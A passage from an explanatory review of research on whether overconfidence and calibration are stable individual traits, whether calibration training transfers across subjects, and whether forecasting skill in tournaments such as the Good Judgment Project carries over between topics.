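Something close to this happened with the baseball fans. The standard deviation of their scores was 1.55 games, about what ten coin flips would give (1.58). Their estimates had a standard deviation of 1.72 and were unrelated to their scores, so nearly half the variation in measured overestimation was luck.

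Binnendyk and Pennycook therefore built a test on which nobody should expect to do well. Participants see ten distorted images for a fraction of a second each and answer, for example, whether the picture was of a chimpanzee or a baseball player. They then estimate how far above chance they scored. Among 302 participants, the average score was slightly above chance, and those who gave higher estimates did no better than the rest (if anything, slightly worse). Higher estimates correlated at 0.34 with belief in conspiracy theories and at 0.30 with claiming to know about things that don't exist, both of which one might associate with unwarranted confidence.

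But leaving accuracy out raises the correlations only modestly. People's overestimation on the image task correlated at 0.18 with their overestimation on a numeracy test and at 0.14 with their overestimation on a test of trick questions. When Binnendyk and Pennycook used the raw estimates from the image task instead, the correlations rose to 0.25 and 0.18. They accept that these are far lower than they would be if all three tests measured the same thing. They say this is because the numeracy and trick-question scores still depend on differences in ability.

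Li and colleagues reply that overconfidence means confidence beyond what one's performance justifies, so any measure of it has to include performance. In their baseball study, the men rated themselves higher relative to others than the women did on all three tasks, and would have seemed more overconfident on all three if judged by confidence alone. But the men also scored higher on the baseball and the puzzles, and after accounting for performance, they overplaced themselves more than the women only on the weights.

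Both sides have a point, and their relative importance depends on the task. When everyone is guessing, all participants have the same expected score, so those who are more confident are also more overconfident. But an able person's high confidence may be justified on a task that requires skill. A forecaster's confidence should be compared with the accuracy that person can expect on questions of that kind, which takes a long test to measure.

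The image task also has a weakness, which is that the wording of the question can make people seem overconfident or underconfident. Binnendyk and Pennycook asked people how far above chance they had scored, and the average estimate was 0.9 points too high. Li and colleagues used such images in their ten-month follow-up but asked for a score out of ten, and the average estimate was 3.2 points too low. In Pennycook's earlier work, most people asked for a score answered zero, although guessing gets about five out of ten right.

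The two camps then worked together on *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, agreeing on the tests and predictions in advance. They gave 942 American adults a set of new tasks on which scores were essentially random. Confidence was consistently related across the tasks, and they jointly concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". Li, Hale and Moore, who were on one of the two teams, still object that the tasks relied on the same kind of confidence rating, so people with a habit of giving high ratings would look consistent whatever the cause of the habit.

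Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) make the strongest case that overconfidence is a trait, in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, which had circulated since 2023. (Binnendyk and Pennycook's paper has the same main title.) They grant that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but when they analyse many measures together, as personality researchers do, they find a "core overconfidence" that is stable over time and common to overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. It persists when they minimise the correlations in accuracy between tasks, so it isn't just a result of some people doing badly on every task without realising it. In the earlier version, according to Binnendyk and Pennycook, the three forms correlated at 0.22 to 0.59 on questions about geography, history, literature and science.

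This is more compatible with the weak correlations than it sounds. Suppose overestimation on any two short tasks correlates at 0.12, as it did among the baseball fans. A combined score from twenty such tasks would have a reliability of about 0.7, respectable for a psychological scale, but would correlate at only about 0.3 with the same person's overestimation on a twenty-first task. A trait can therefore be real and detectable with enough data, but of little use for predicting how much someone will overestimate themselves on one short test in a new subject.

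It is also hard to recognise well-calibrated people by their personalities. Lawson and colleagues find that core overconfidence is related to narcissism and to actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. Li and colleagues found only scattered links with such traits. In their baseball study, open-minded thinkers overestimated themselves less on the puzzles, mostly because they solved more of them without expecting to solve more. Among Jonsson and Allwood's students, those who said they enjoyed hard thinking had better resolution on the vocabulary test but slightly worse calibration.

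### Knowing which answers to trust

A person can avoid overconfidence on average without knowing which of their answers are wrong. Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019), in *Does domain matter?*, tested 136 people on general knowledge, financial calculations, probability calculations and recognising emotions. People who resisted overconfidence on one task tended to do so on the others, but resolution, the ability to tell one's right answers from wrong ones, did not carry over on either of two measures. They conclude that calibration is general and resolution may be specific to the task. However, they use calibration to mean resistance to overconfidence, which a habit of giving modest ratings could produce on any set of hard questions.

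Resolution is hard to compare between tasks because it depends on how well people perform each one. Many researchers therefore use a ratio called metacognitive efficiency, or meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well someone tells the right option from the wrong one, and meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce that person's confidence ratings if no information were lost between choosing an answer and rating it. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it is lost.

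Studies disagree on whether this ratio carries over between seeing and remembering. Hu, Yang and Luo (2022), in *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings*, count two that found a correlation and three that did not, along with a 2018 meta-analysis that found no significant correlation. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, attribute some of the disagreement to task format. One study that found a correlation had people choose between two options in both tasks, while one that found none used that format in only one task.

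Studies with larger samples tend to find that metacognitive efficiency is partly shared across tasks. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* tested 181 people on four tasks covering perception and three kinds of memory, and reports substantial shared variance in efficiency. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* draws on ten tasks and between 253 and 547 adults in Denmark and Poland. It supports a weak general ability, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. Correlations between tasks were higher when the researchers estimated everyone's efficiency jointly in one statistical model, which reduces the noise in each person's score.

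Questions about economics and elections are presumably both cognitive, so resolution may carry over between them better than it does from perception to memory. But the perception and memory tasks are laboratory tasks that take about an hour, and knowing which word memories to trust may have little to do with knowing which political forecasts to trust.

### Why confidence is steadier than calibration

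Confidence is the most stable measure in these studies. Among Jonsson and Allwood's students, average confidence correlated at 0.85 to 0.87 between sittings of the vocabulary test, the share of right answers at 0.68 to 0.74, and overconfidence at 0.53 to 0.59. Among Li and colleagues' football fans, estimated scores correlated at 0.46 from one week to the next, and actual scores at 0.14.

In Bornstein and Zickafoose's experiments, average confidence carried over from one subject to another, but accuracy hardly did. They say that consistent use of the rating scale may account for the stability of overconfidence and calibration, but not for the weaker stability of resolution. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, studies of many tasks have found a broad trait of confidence. People with higher cognitive ability have more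 of this trait on average, but it is distinct from ability.

Hu and colleagues offer an account of what people carry with them from task to task. In their model, a person rating an answer combines two things, the experience of answering that particular question and a prior belief about how good they are at such tasks. The weight on experience is

P = 1 / (1 + σ²)

where σ is larger the more loosely the person thinks the experience tracks the truth. Someone with a low P gives similar ratings to every answer, close to their general opinion of themselves. Someone with a high P gives ratings that vary a lot from one answer to the next.

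In their first experiment, 68 people judged which of two rectangles contained more blue, and tried to recognise words from lists they had studied. Across three experiments and a set of meta-analyses of published data, P correlated between perception and memory, but metacognitive efficiency correlated only weakly. Efficiency did not always carry over even between two perceptual tasks. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that people form confidence in much the same way across tasks, but the experiences they rely on are better guides in some tasks than in others. For example, an answer that comes to mind easily may usually be right in a vocabulary test but wrong on trick questions.

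Calibration is less stable across subjects than confidence, perhaps because people bring their habits of confidence to every subject, while how often they are right also depends on the questions.

### The same people, different amounts of error

Even when people keep the same ranking across tasks, the amount of overconfidence can differ. These are the averages for the same groups on different tasks. For the fans in Li and colleagues' study, confidence is the score they estimated after each task.

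| Study | Task | Confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and Zickafoose, first experiment | General knowledge | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| | Visitors | 74% | 55% | 19 points |
| Bornstein and Zickafoose, second experiment | General knowledge | 58% | 47% | 11 points |
| | Film clip | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Jonsson and Allwood | Vocabulary | 47% | 49% | −2 points |
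| | Logical and spatial | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Li and colleagues | Baseball | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| | Visual puzzles | 42% | 44% | −2 points |
| | Body weights | 54% | 18% | 36 points |

The level carried over well in Bornstein and Zickafoose's experiments, even in the first, where one test was much harder than the other. It did not carry over in the other two studies. The fans' results on the baseball and the puzzles would not have predicted their large overestimation on the weights.

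The hard-easy effect can't fully explain the Swedish result. The two tests were about equally difficult, and the students were more confident on the one where they got fewer right. Jonsson and Allwood suggest that people work through a logical problem in several steps and that each step gives them more reason to believe their answer, but they did not test this. Their study gives the clearest example of people keeping a similar rank in overconfidence across subjects while the average level changes. The ranking of students was similar in both subjects, but the group as a whole went from slight underconfidence to 12 points of overconfidence.

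Trick questions show the same problem in a more extreme form. One asks what place you are in if you pass the person in second place in a race. (The answer is second.) *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports on studies with German, American and Portuguese participants, who were as confident in their wrong answers to questions like this as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. Anyone who had used the general-knowledge test to judge how often participants were right at that level of confidence would have been badly misled about the trick questions.

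Bornstein and Zickafoose's second experiment also tested whether correcting overconfidence on one subject would reduce it on another. Before the questions about the film, they told some students that they had been overconfident on the quiz, and told others that people in general are. This one sentence of feedback lowered students' average confidence in their answers about the film to 56%, compared with 69% for students who heard neither message, and lowered their overconfidence to 6 points, compared with 17.

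It did not improve their resolution, which a blanket correction would not be expected to change, or their calibration score. The calibration result is hard to interpret because the groups were so small. Cutting overconfidence from 17 points to 6 should have reduced the squared error by about 0.025, and chance alone could produce a difference nearly that large.

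## Do calibrated professionals and trained people stay calibrated outside their field?

Weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who get regular feedback on their judgements, are well calibrated in their own fields. Researchers know much less about how well calibrated such people are on other subjects, because most studies test professionals only in their own field.

### Calibration at work

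In Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's classic studies of American weather forecasters, rain fell about as often as the forecasters said it would across most of the probability scale. But the studies only tested weather forecasts, so they can't show whether the same people would be well calibrated about elections.

Physicians did far worse in a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981). They estimated the chance of pneumonia in clinic patients with a cough, and when they put it at nearly 90%, fewer than one patient in five had the disease. Perhaps they gave high numbers because missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Testing them on questions outside medicine might have shown whether they were overconfident in general or this task was hard, but the study did not do so.

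A little evidence exists on how well calibrated bridge players are outside the game. Keren found in 1987 that expert players were very well calibrated about whether a contract would succeed. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite Keren's unpublished 1985 manuscript on the calibration of experts and lay people, along with a 1985 study by Solomon and colleagues, as evidence that calibration does not easily generalise from one task to another. Wagenaar and Keren (1985), in *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers*, compared dealers with statistical experts and lay people. Comparing groups can show whether an occupation goes with good calibration, but testing for transfer requires comparing each dealer's calibration on cards with the same dealer's calibration on something else.

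The psychology graduate students described earlier were equally well calibrated on tests inside and outside their field. But they had no special record of good calibration, so their results don't show whether a weather forecaster's skill would carry over to other subjects.

Studies of intelligence analysts come closer to testing whether calibration carries over to another field. In 2014 and 2018, Mandel and Barnes studied more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found them underconfident on the whole. Kelly and Mandel then gave 70 Canadian analysts questions about the populations of large cities. The analysts were underconfident on true/false statements, such as one comparing New York's 2020 population with Tokyo's, but badly overconfident when they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence, because analysts may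 hedge at work to avoid blame but had no reason to hedge on a quiz.

Kelly and Mandel point out that analysts' forecasts at work resemble the true/false questions more than the ranges, so a professional habit may have carried over because of the questions' format rather than their subject. Difficulty could also explain the result. The analysts got 80% of the true/false questions right before any training, and most groups are underconfident on questions that easy. People in an earlier experiment had got about 69% right. The 70 analysts also may not have been the people who made the forecasts.

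### Feedback training and its limits

Training studies can test transfer more directly, because researchers choose which subject people practise on. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

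*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that overconfidence among the 12 people in the longer course fell from 6.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and their squared calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.005. It suggests that they improved so quickly because they had learned to make a simple adjustment to the numbers they reported.

The training carried over modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. According to Koriat and colleagues, it failed on tasks with the same answer format but different content. They take this to suggest that overconfidence doesn't come only from turning a feeling into the wrong number, since correcting that error should help on any subject. But such a correction could also fail because the new questions were easier or harder than the old ones.

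Training on several subjects may carry over better than training on one. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, cite experiments by Adams and Adams in which training on a series of tasks improved calibration on a separate task, though less than on the trained tasks. They suggest that people often fail to notice that a skill learned on one kind of problem applies to another, and that more varied examples help them notice.

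Their own experiment tested whether calibration training on general knowledge would also help in petroleum engineering. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. The questions included how many countries the Nile crosses and how much stiffer sandstone is than coal. After a first general-knowledge test, the researchers sent about half of the students a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. Two of these students did badly on a short quiz about the document and were moved to the control group, which left 25 trained students and 29 controls.

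Trained and untrained students did equally well on the engineering test, so the comparison with the control group shows no transfer. The trained students' ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time before the training, 59% of the time on a second general-knowledge test, and 50% of the time on the engineering test. Compared only with their own starting point, they seem to have kept about half of the improvement.

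The experiment was too small to show how much of the benefit transferred. The results are compatible with anything from none of it to most of it. Even on general knowledge, the difference between the groups was only moderately clear (p = 0.03), and the experiment would probably have missed a benefit half that size. The comparison is also complicated by prior learning, since 72% of the untrained students had previously learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained ones. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was well short of complete.

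### Does practice on trivia improve real-world estimates?

The consultant Douglas Hubbard says that training people to be calibrated on trivia also improves their real-world forecasts. His firm, Hubbard Decision Research, has trained more than a thousand people since 2001, and he reports that 80% of them become perfectly calibrated on trivia after a few hours. His evidence for better forecasts includes a comparison with untrained people, but people were not randomly assigned to the training, so the groups may have differed from the start. Critics also object that he does not provide the underlying data.

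*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, whose author attended one of the firm's webinars, describes the training as an abbreviated version of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 exercise. If that is right, their finding of limited transfer is a reason to doubt that success on trivia ensures calibration in other fields.

Short tests can also make people look better calibrated than they are. In the firm's online course, people give 20 ranges at 90% confidence and learn that they are probably overconfident if fewer than 14 contain the right answer. But someone whose ranges contain the right answer only 75% of the time would still get at least 14 right on about four tests out of five.

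Kelly and Mandel independently tested this course on their 70 analysts. It takes three to four hours and includes six general knowledge tests with feedback. It also teaches the equivalent bet. If you are 80% sure of an answer, you imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if you are right and spinning a wheel that gives you an 80% chance of winning $1,000. You lower your confidence if you prefer the wheel and raise it if you prefer to bet on your answer. The course also teaches the premortem, in which people assume their answer is wrong and explain why.

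The analysts answered questions about city populations about a week before the course, and a different but similar set a few days after it. The averages and test statistics that Kelly and Mandel report imply roughly these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 90% ranges that contained the true population | 38% | 74% |
| Average confidence on true/false questions | 70% | 62% |
| Right answers on true/false questions | 80% | 76% |

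The ranges improved a lot, and the course had not focused on city populations, so some of the training carried over to new material. But the analysts were already underconfident on the true/false questions, and they became more so. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general, without making them better at judging how much they knew. Analysts who improved more on one task also didn't tend to improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.06).

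That correlation is weak evidence, because each analyst answered only 20 questions of each type before and after the course, and score changes on such short tests are mostly noise. The opposite effects on the two tasks are stronger evidence. Someone who had become better at judging their own knowledge should have raised their confidence on the true/false questions and widened their ranges.

The study had no control group, so the analysts might have improved on the ranges without the course. That seems unlikely to explain much of such a large change, since the untrained students in the engineering experiment did not improve when they took further tests. A more serious limitation for Hubbard's claim is that questions about city populations are still quiz questions, so the study doesn't show that the analysts' forecasts at work improved. Those forecasts may already have been underconfident.

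Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested general calibration training on forecasts of real events in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. After matching students with similar characteristics, the researchers found that under 30 minutes of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy. This is better evidence that general practice can help with forecasting than results from a second quiz would be. But matching only accounts for differences the researchers measured, and football forecasts can be made often and checked quickly, unlike most forecasts that companies and governments need.

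Some older experiments also suggest that forecasting may not need a different kind of calibration from trivia, at least for events within a month. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research, describes three experiments by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which people predicted events of the coming month, such as elections and sports results. Their calibration was almost the same as for equally difficult questions about the past. But these are group averages for people without training, and they don't show that someone who improves on trivia will also improve on forecasts.

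### What general training can teach

People can learn to report lower confidence without getting better at telling which of their answers are right. In another experiment described by Perceptronics, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence, including themselves. They also tested 12 untrained people and 15 people they had trained a year earlier. Unlike the untrained group, the researchers were slightly underconfident on average. But their calibration curves were just as flat as the untrained group's, meaning the share of right answers rose too little as confidence rose.

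Lichtenstein and Fischhoff call this a technical correction and believe it is all anyone can gain from reading about overconfidence. In terms of the recalibration formula, the researchers had shifted their probabilities downward without correcting the slope. That improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones, as it did for the intelligence analysts.

After a year, the trained group still did somewhat better than the untrained group. This suggests that feedback can have a lasting effect, although six of the trained people had seen all 500 questions during training.

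Explaining the probability scale in more detail does not seem to be enough to improve calibration. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981), people's performance did not change after they received extensive instructions on probability and calibration. Feedback on people's own answers has worked better. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated.

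Looking for reasons one might be wrong is a more promising general technique, because it makes people reconsider the question itself. Koriat and colleagues had 68 people answer ten questions in the usual way, then ten more for which they first listed reasons for and against each possible answer. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, partly because people became less confident and partly because they got more answers right (67%, up from 63%). The questions covered history, literature, geography and nature, and nobody received feedback.

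In a second experiment, writing one reason against the chosen answer reduced the squared calibration error from 0.015 to 0.009, while writing one reason in favour made almost no difference. People found it hard to argue against their own answers, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group because most or all of the reasons they wrote supported their answers.

The technique doesn't always work, though. Perceptronics reports a later experiment by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein in which listing reasons for and against did not help. Kelly and Mandel warn that a premortem may lower people's confidence even when it is already too low. The technique is most useful for people who already know they tend to be overconfident on that kind of question.

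People generally need results from a domain to learn whether they are too confident or too cautious in it. A manager can learn from a quiz that "90% sure" is a strong claim, but not whether their sales forecasts are too confident or too cautious. Royal Dutch Shell trained its geologists to be calibrated in the predictions they had to make at work, and they reportedly became well calibrated about which sites would produce oil.

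Even feedback from the right domain doesn't always help. Kelly and Mandel cite a 2023 study by Doussau and colleagues, on predicting the results of cancer trials, as an exception to the general finding that feedback improves calibration. The kind of feedback also matters. In one experiment, feedback on people's own performance reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. Feedback about the task itself improved resolution but also made people more overconfident.

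## Does forecasting skill extend across topics?

In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities for real events in many subjects, such as elections, missile tests and price changes, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The people who do best tend to keep doing best, even as the questions change. But most of this evidence is about accuracy, and almost none compares one person's calibration in two subjects.

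### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, launched a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events in its first two years. IARPA chose the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device, whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt and whether China would have a serious outbreak of bird flu. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts until they closed.

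On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, the forecasters averaged 0.30, while giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. After the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each, the researchers identified the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

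The project called its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), it chose them only by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. They were probably lucky as well as skilled, so their scores should fall back towards the average the next year. On a bell curve, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. If scores in successive years correlated at 0.6, that lead would shrink to about 1.4.

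In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) report that superforecasters became more accurate instead of regressing to the mean, which suggests that skill explained at least part of their success. But after their promotion, superforecasters also shared more information and discussed questions more than ordinary teams did, so their later scores reflect both their own skill and help from very good teammates.

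The researchers also ran experiments within the tournament, randomly assigning people to work alone or in teams and giving some of them a short training module. The module taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where these existed, and beware of wishful thinking and hindsight. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists this kind of training among the reasons the project beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts.

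This table shows how strongly each trait, condition or habit correlated with accuracy among the 743 forecasters. Positive numbers mean better forecasts.

| Trait, condition or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
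| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

If about half the forecasters had the training, a correlation of 0.17 means it improved accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. The lessons were general and the questions ranged widely, so this is some evidence that training transfers across topics. But it doesn't show whether the training improved calibration, resolution or both.

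Frequent updating had the strongest correlation with accuracy, partly because events get easier to predict as their date approaches, and people who keep revising have more late forecasts in their average. When Mellers, Stone and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, but the other associations remained strong.

### One skill or several?

The forecasters' scores had a Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of reliability, of 0.88. This doesn't prove a general skill, because with 199 questions, an alpha of 0.88 requires an average correlation between questions of only about 0.04. Alpha would still be 0.88 if half the questions were about politics and half about economics, skill at one was unrelated to skill at the other, and the questions within each half correlated at 0.07.

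Mellers, Stone and colleagues looked for divisions in forecasting skill by scoring people separately on different regions (such as the eurozone, Latin America and China), on different answer formats, and on short, medium and long questions. People who did well in one category tended to do well in the others. In each of the three analyses, a single factor accounted for a large share of the variation.

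This is the closest that research on these tournaments comes to splitting questions by topic, and it supports the idea that forecasters who rank well on one topic also rank well on others, at least for accuracy. But the questions about Latin America and China are all about politics and economics, so the result doesn't show that someone who forecasts elections well will also forecast clinical trials well.

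A finer split would need a lot of data. If any two questions correlate at 0.04, two topics with 20 questions each would correlate at only about 0.4, even if forecasting were a single skill. Measuring calibration by topic is harder still. The average forecaster attempted 121 questions, or about 12 for each of ten topics. With 12 forecasts at 80%, the share of events that happen has a standard error of nearly 12 points, so most real differences between topics would be hard to distinguish from chance.

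### Separating skill from difficulty

Tournament participants usually choose which questions to answer and when, so a simple average of their scores favors people who pick easy questions or wait until the answer is nearly obvious. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, corrects for this by estimating each person's skill and each question's difficulty together.

Giving the right answer a 90% chance is a poor result if the other forecasters gave it 97% on average, but a good one if they gave it 55%. The model also estimates how well each question separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, and it gives little weight to a question on which people who do well elsewhere do no better than others.

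Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used a version that also allows for timing:

accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error

Here t is the time left until the outcome. The typical accuracy on the question is b₀ when the outcome is far off and b₁ at the end, and b₂ sets how fast accuracy moves from b₀ to b₁. The forecaster's skill is θ, and λ is how much skill matters on that question.

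They applied the model to two seasons of a later IARPA tournament. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast 188 geopolitical questions, and in 2019, 547 paid online workers forecast 398. Skill estimated from the first half of the questions correlated with skill estimated from the second half at 0.36 in 2018 and 0.66 in 2019. The 2018 correlation was probably lower partly because the volunteers answered only 14 questions on average, while the paid workers answered 55.

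Once 20 questions had resolved, people's record in the tournament predicted their later accuracy better than measures of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. After 80 questions in 2018, a model that combined these measures with an item response score for past accuracy explained 57% of the variance in later accuracy. With a simple average of past accuracy instead of that score, the model explained 34%.

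The 57% is a share of the estimated lasting differences between forecasters, not of all the variation in how well individual forecasts turn out, much of which is luck. When Himmelstein and colleagues compared their skill estimates with scores on a new set of questions, the correlations were 0.41 in 2018 and 0.55 in 2019, so the estimates accounted for 17% and 30% of the variance in those scores.

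These results show that skill persists over time, but not that it carries over between topics. The early and late questions were both geopolitical, so someone who was good only at commodity prices could have done well in both halves. The model can't be used to identify such a specialist, because it gives each person a single θ for all questions. Himmelstein and colleagues call the questions' domain specificity a shortcoming and leave open how far their results would generalise.

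Before the tournament, people took a true/false quiz on political affairs and rated their confidence in each answer. Those who were more overconfident on the quiz later made slightly less accurate forecasts, with a correlation of about −0.14 in both seasons. Overconfidence therefore explained only about 2% of the variance in accuracy, but the quizzes were short (50 questions in 2018 and 15 in 2019), so noise will have weakened the correlation.

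### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Organisations often can't wait nine months to find out who forecasts well, so Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, they report that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of events.

This 75% is again a share of the differences between people, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between the test and forecasters' overall accuracy. Because no test can predict the luck in someone's score, either at least 75% of the variation in the scores was repeatable, or the calculation had already removed some of the noise.

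The reasoning tasks alone explain less of the variation in forecasting accuracy. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same project, in which 1,194 people took cognitive tests and forecast 36 quantities. Their combined test scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.67, which means the scores explained about 45% of the variance. One of the most informative tasks measured denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10. In the pilot study, calibration on general-knowledge questions was among the least informative measures, meaning it was only weakly related to the ability the other tests had in common.

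The forecasting questions in the test closely resemble the ones it predicts. In the pilot, they covered economics, politics and popular entertainment, and all involved forecasting the future value of a time series. One question in the main study was how much US food prices would rise over the 12 months to May 2024. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes a study plan that used three waves of the survey to predict accuracy in two others, about a month apart. The plan separated the questions by date, not by subject, so the 75% measures how well accuracy repeats on the same kinds of question.

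The high figure may also depend on who took part. The pilot study recruited 170 people on Facebook, and the cognitive tests were more informative about weak forecasters than about strong ones. Predicting who will do well is easier in a group that includes people who struggle with percentages than in a panel of specialists. In the Good Judgment Project, where everyone had a degree, the correlation between abstract reasoning and accuracy was only 0.23.

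The best evidence here for transfer comes from the superforecasters who took the test. They had earned the title mostly by giving probabilities for geopolitical events. Two-thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile, compared with about a quarter if their tournament record had been irrelevant. Their advantage therefore partly carried over to a test with a different format and a somewhat different mix of subjects, though reasoning tasks made up part of their scores.

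### Superforecasters on reasoning tasks

Mellers, Baker and colleagues tested whether accurate forecasters are also good at other kinds of judgement. They gave two surveys, six months apart, to superforecasters, ordinary tournament forecasters and undergraduates. The first survey had 340 participants and the second had 343, and some of the forecasters took both.

They measured coherence, which is agreement with the rules of logic and probability, with problems like this one. One percent of women of a certain age have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? The answer is about 8%. The table shows the share of each group that got some of these problems right.

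| Problem | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Choosing the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a test that can't affect treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |

Superforecasters were more likely than others to know or apply the right method for a probability problem, but those who got one wrong were usually about as far off as everyone else.

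Other tasks measured consistency and discrimination. People read statements such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal" and gave the number they thought the probability phrase meant, along with its lowest and highest plausible values. Superforecasters gave narrower ranges than the other groups in 15 of 20 comparisons, which Mellers, Baker and colleagues count as consistency. But the event described changed superforecasters' reading of the phrase about as much as it changed other people's. Superforecasters also put "almost certain" and "almost impossible" further apart than the other groups did. The study uses "discrimination" to mean this separation, not resolution.

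Superforecasters did best or tied for best on every task. A combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, and correcting for noise raised both figures above 0.7. Mellers, Baker and colleagues conclude that good judgement may be more unified than people had thought. However, training and teamwork may explain some of the advantage, because the ordinary forecasters in this comparison had no training in probabilistic reasoning and worked alone.

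None of these tasks measures calibration in a second subject. In the phrase task, participants said what "likely" means in a statement about an event, not how likely the event was, so there were no outcomes to score. The breast cancer problem supplies every number needed for the answer, so someone can solve it and still be overconfident in a field where nobody knows the base rate.

### From tournaments to a new subject

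Someone with a good tournament record is more likely to be accurate in a new subject. The record is weaker evidence about their calibration there, because Brier scores also reflect resolution. In AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a forecaster who is always 93% sure and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13, close to the best superforecasters. By the same formula, someone who is always 80% sure and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, roughly the middle of the tournament. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only because one knows more than the other.

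Skilled forecasters in these tournaments were also usually well calibrated, but they had advantages that they may lack in a new subject. Most questions resolved within months, people could look up public information, and they got regular feedback from scores and leaderboards. They would get no such feedback on events thirty years away, and frequent updating wouldn't help much if little news arrived before anyone had to act on the forecast.

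The people in these studies had also selected themselves. In the 2018 tournament, 1,939 people signed up with the research group, but only 559 made any forecasts, and the analysis covers the 326 who made at least five. Mellers, Stone and colleagues likewise included only people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. Such people may work hard on any subject that interests them, but they may not work as hard on one that someone else assigns.

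Forecasters' records can also depend on which questions they choose to answer. The Good Judgment Project encouraged people to answer when they thought they knew more than the average forecaster in their group. During the tournament, anyone who skipped a question got the group's average score on it, and the later analysis left these questions out. Adjusting for difficulty can't fully correct for this choice, because a question that is hard for most people may be easy for the few who follow the politics of the country involved. So someone's record on the topics they chose may be of little use in predicting how well they would forecast the ones they avoided.

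### Do generalists beat specialists?

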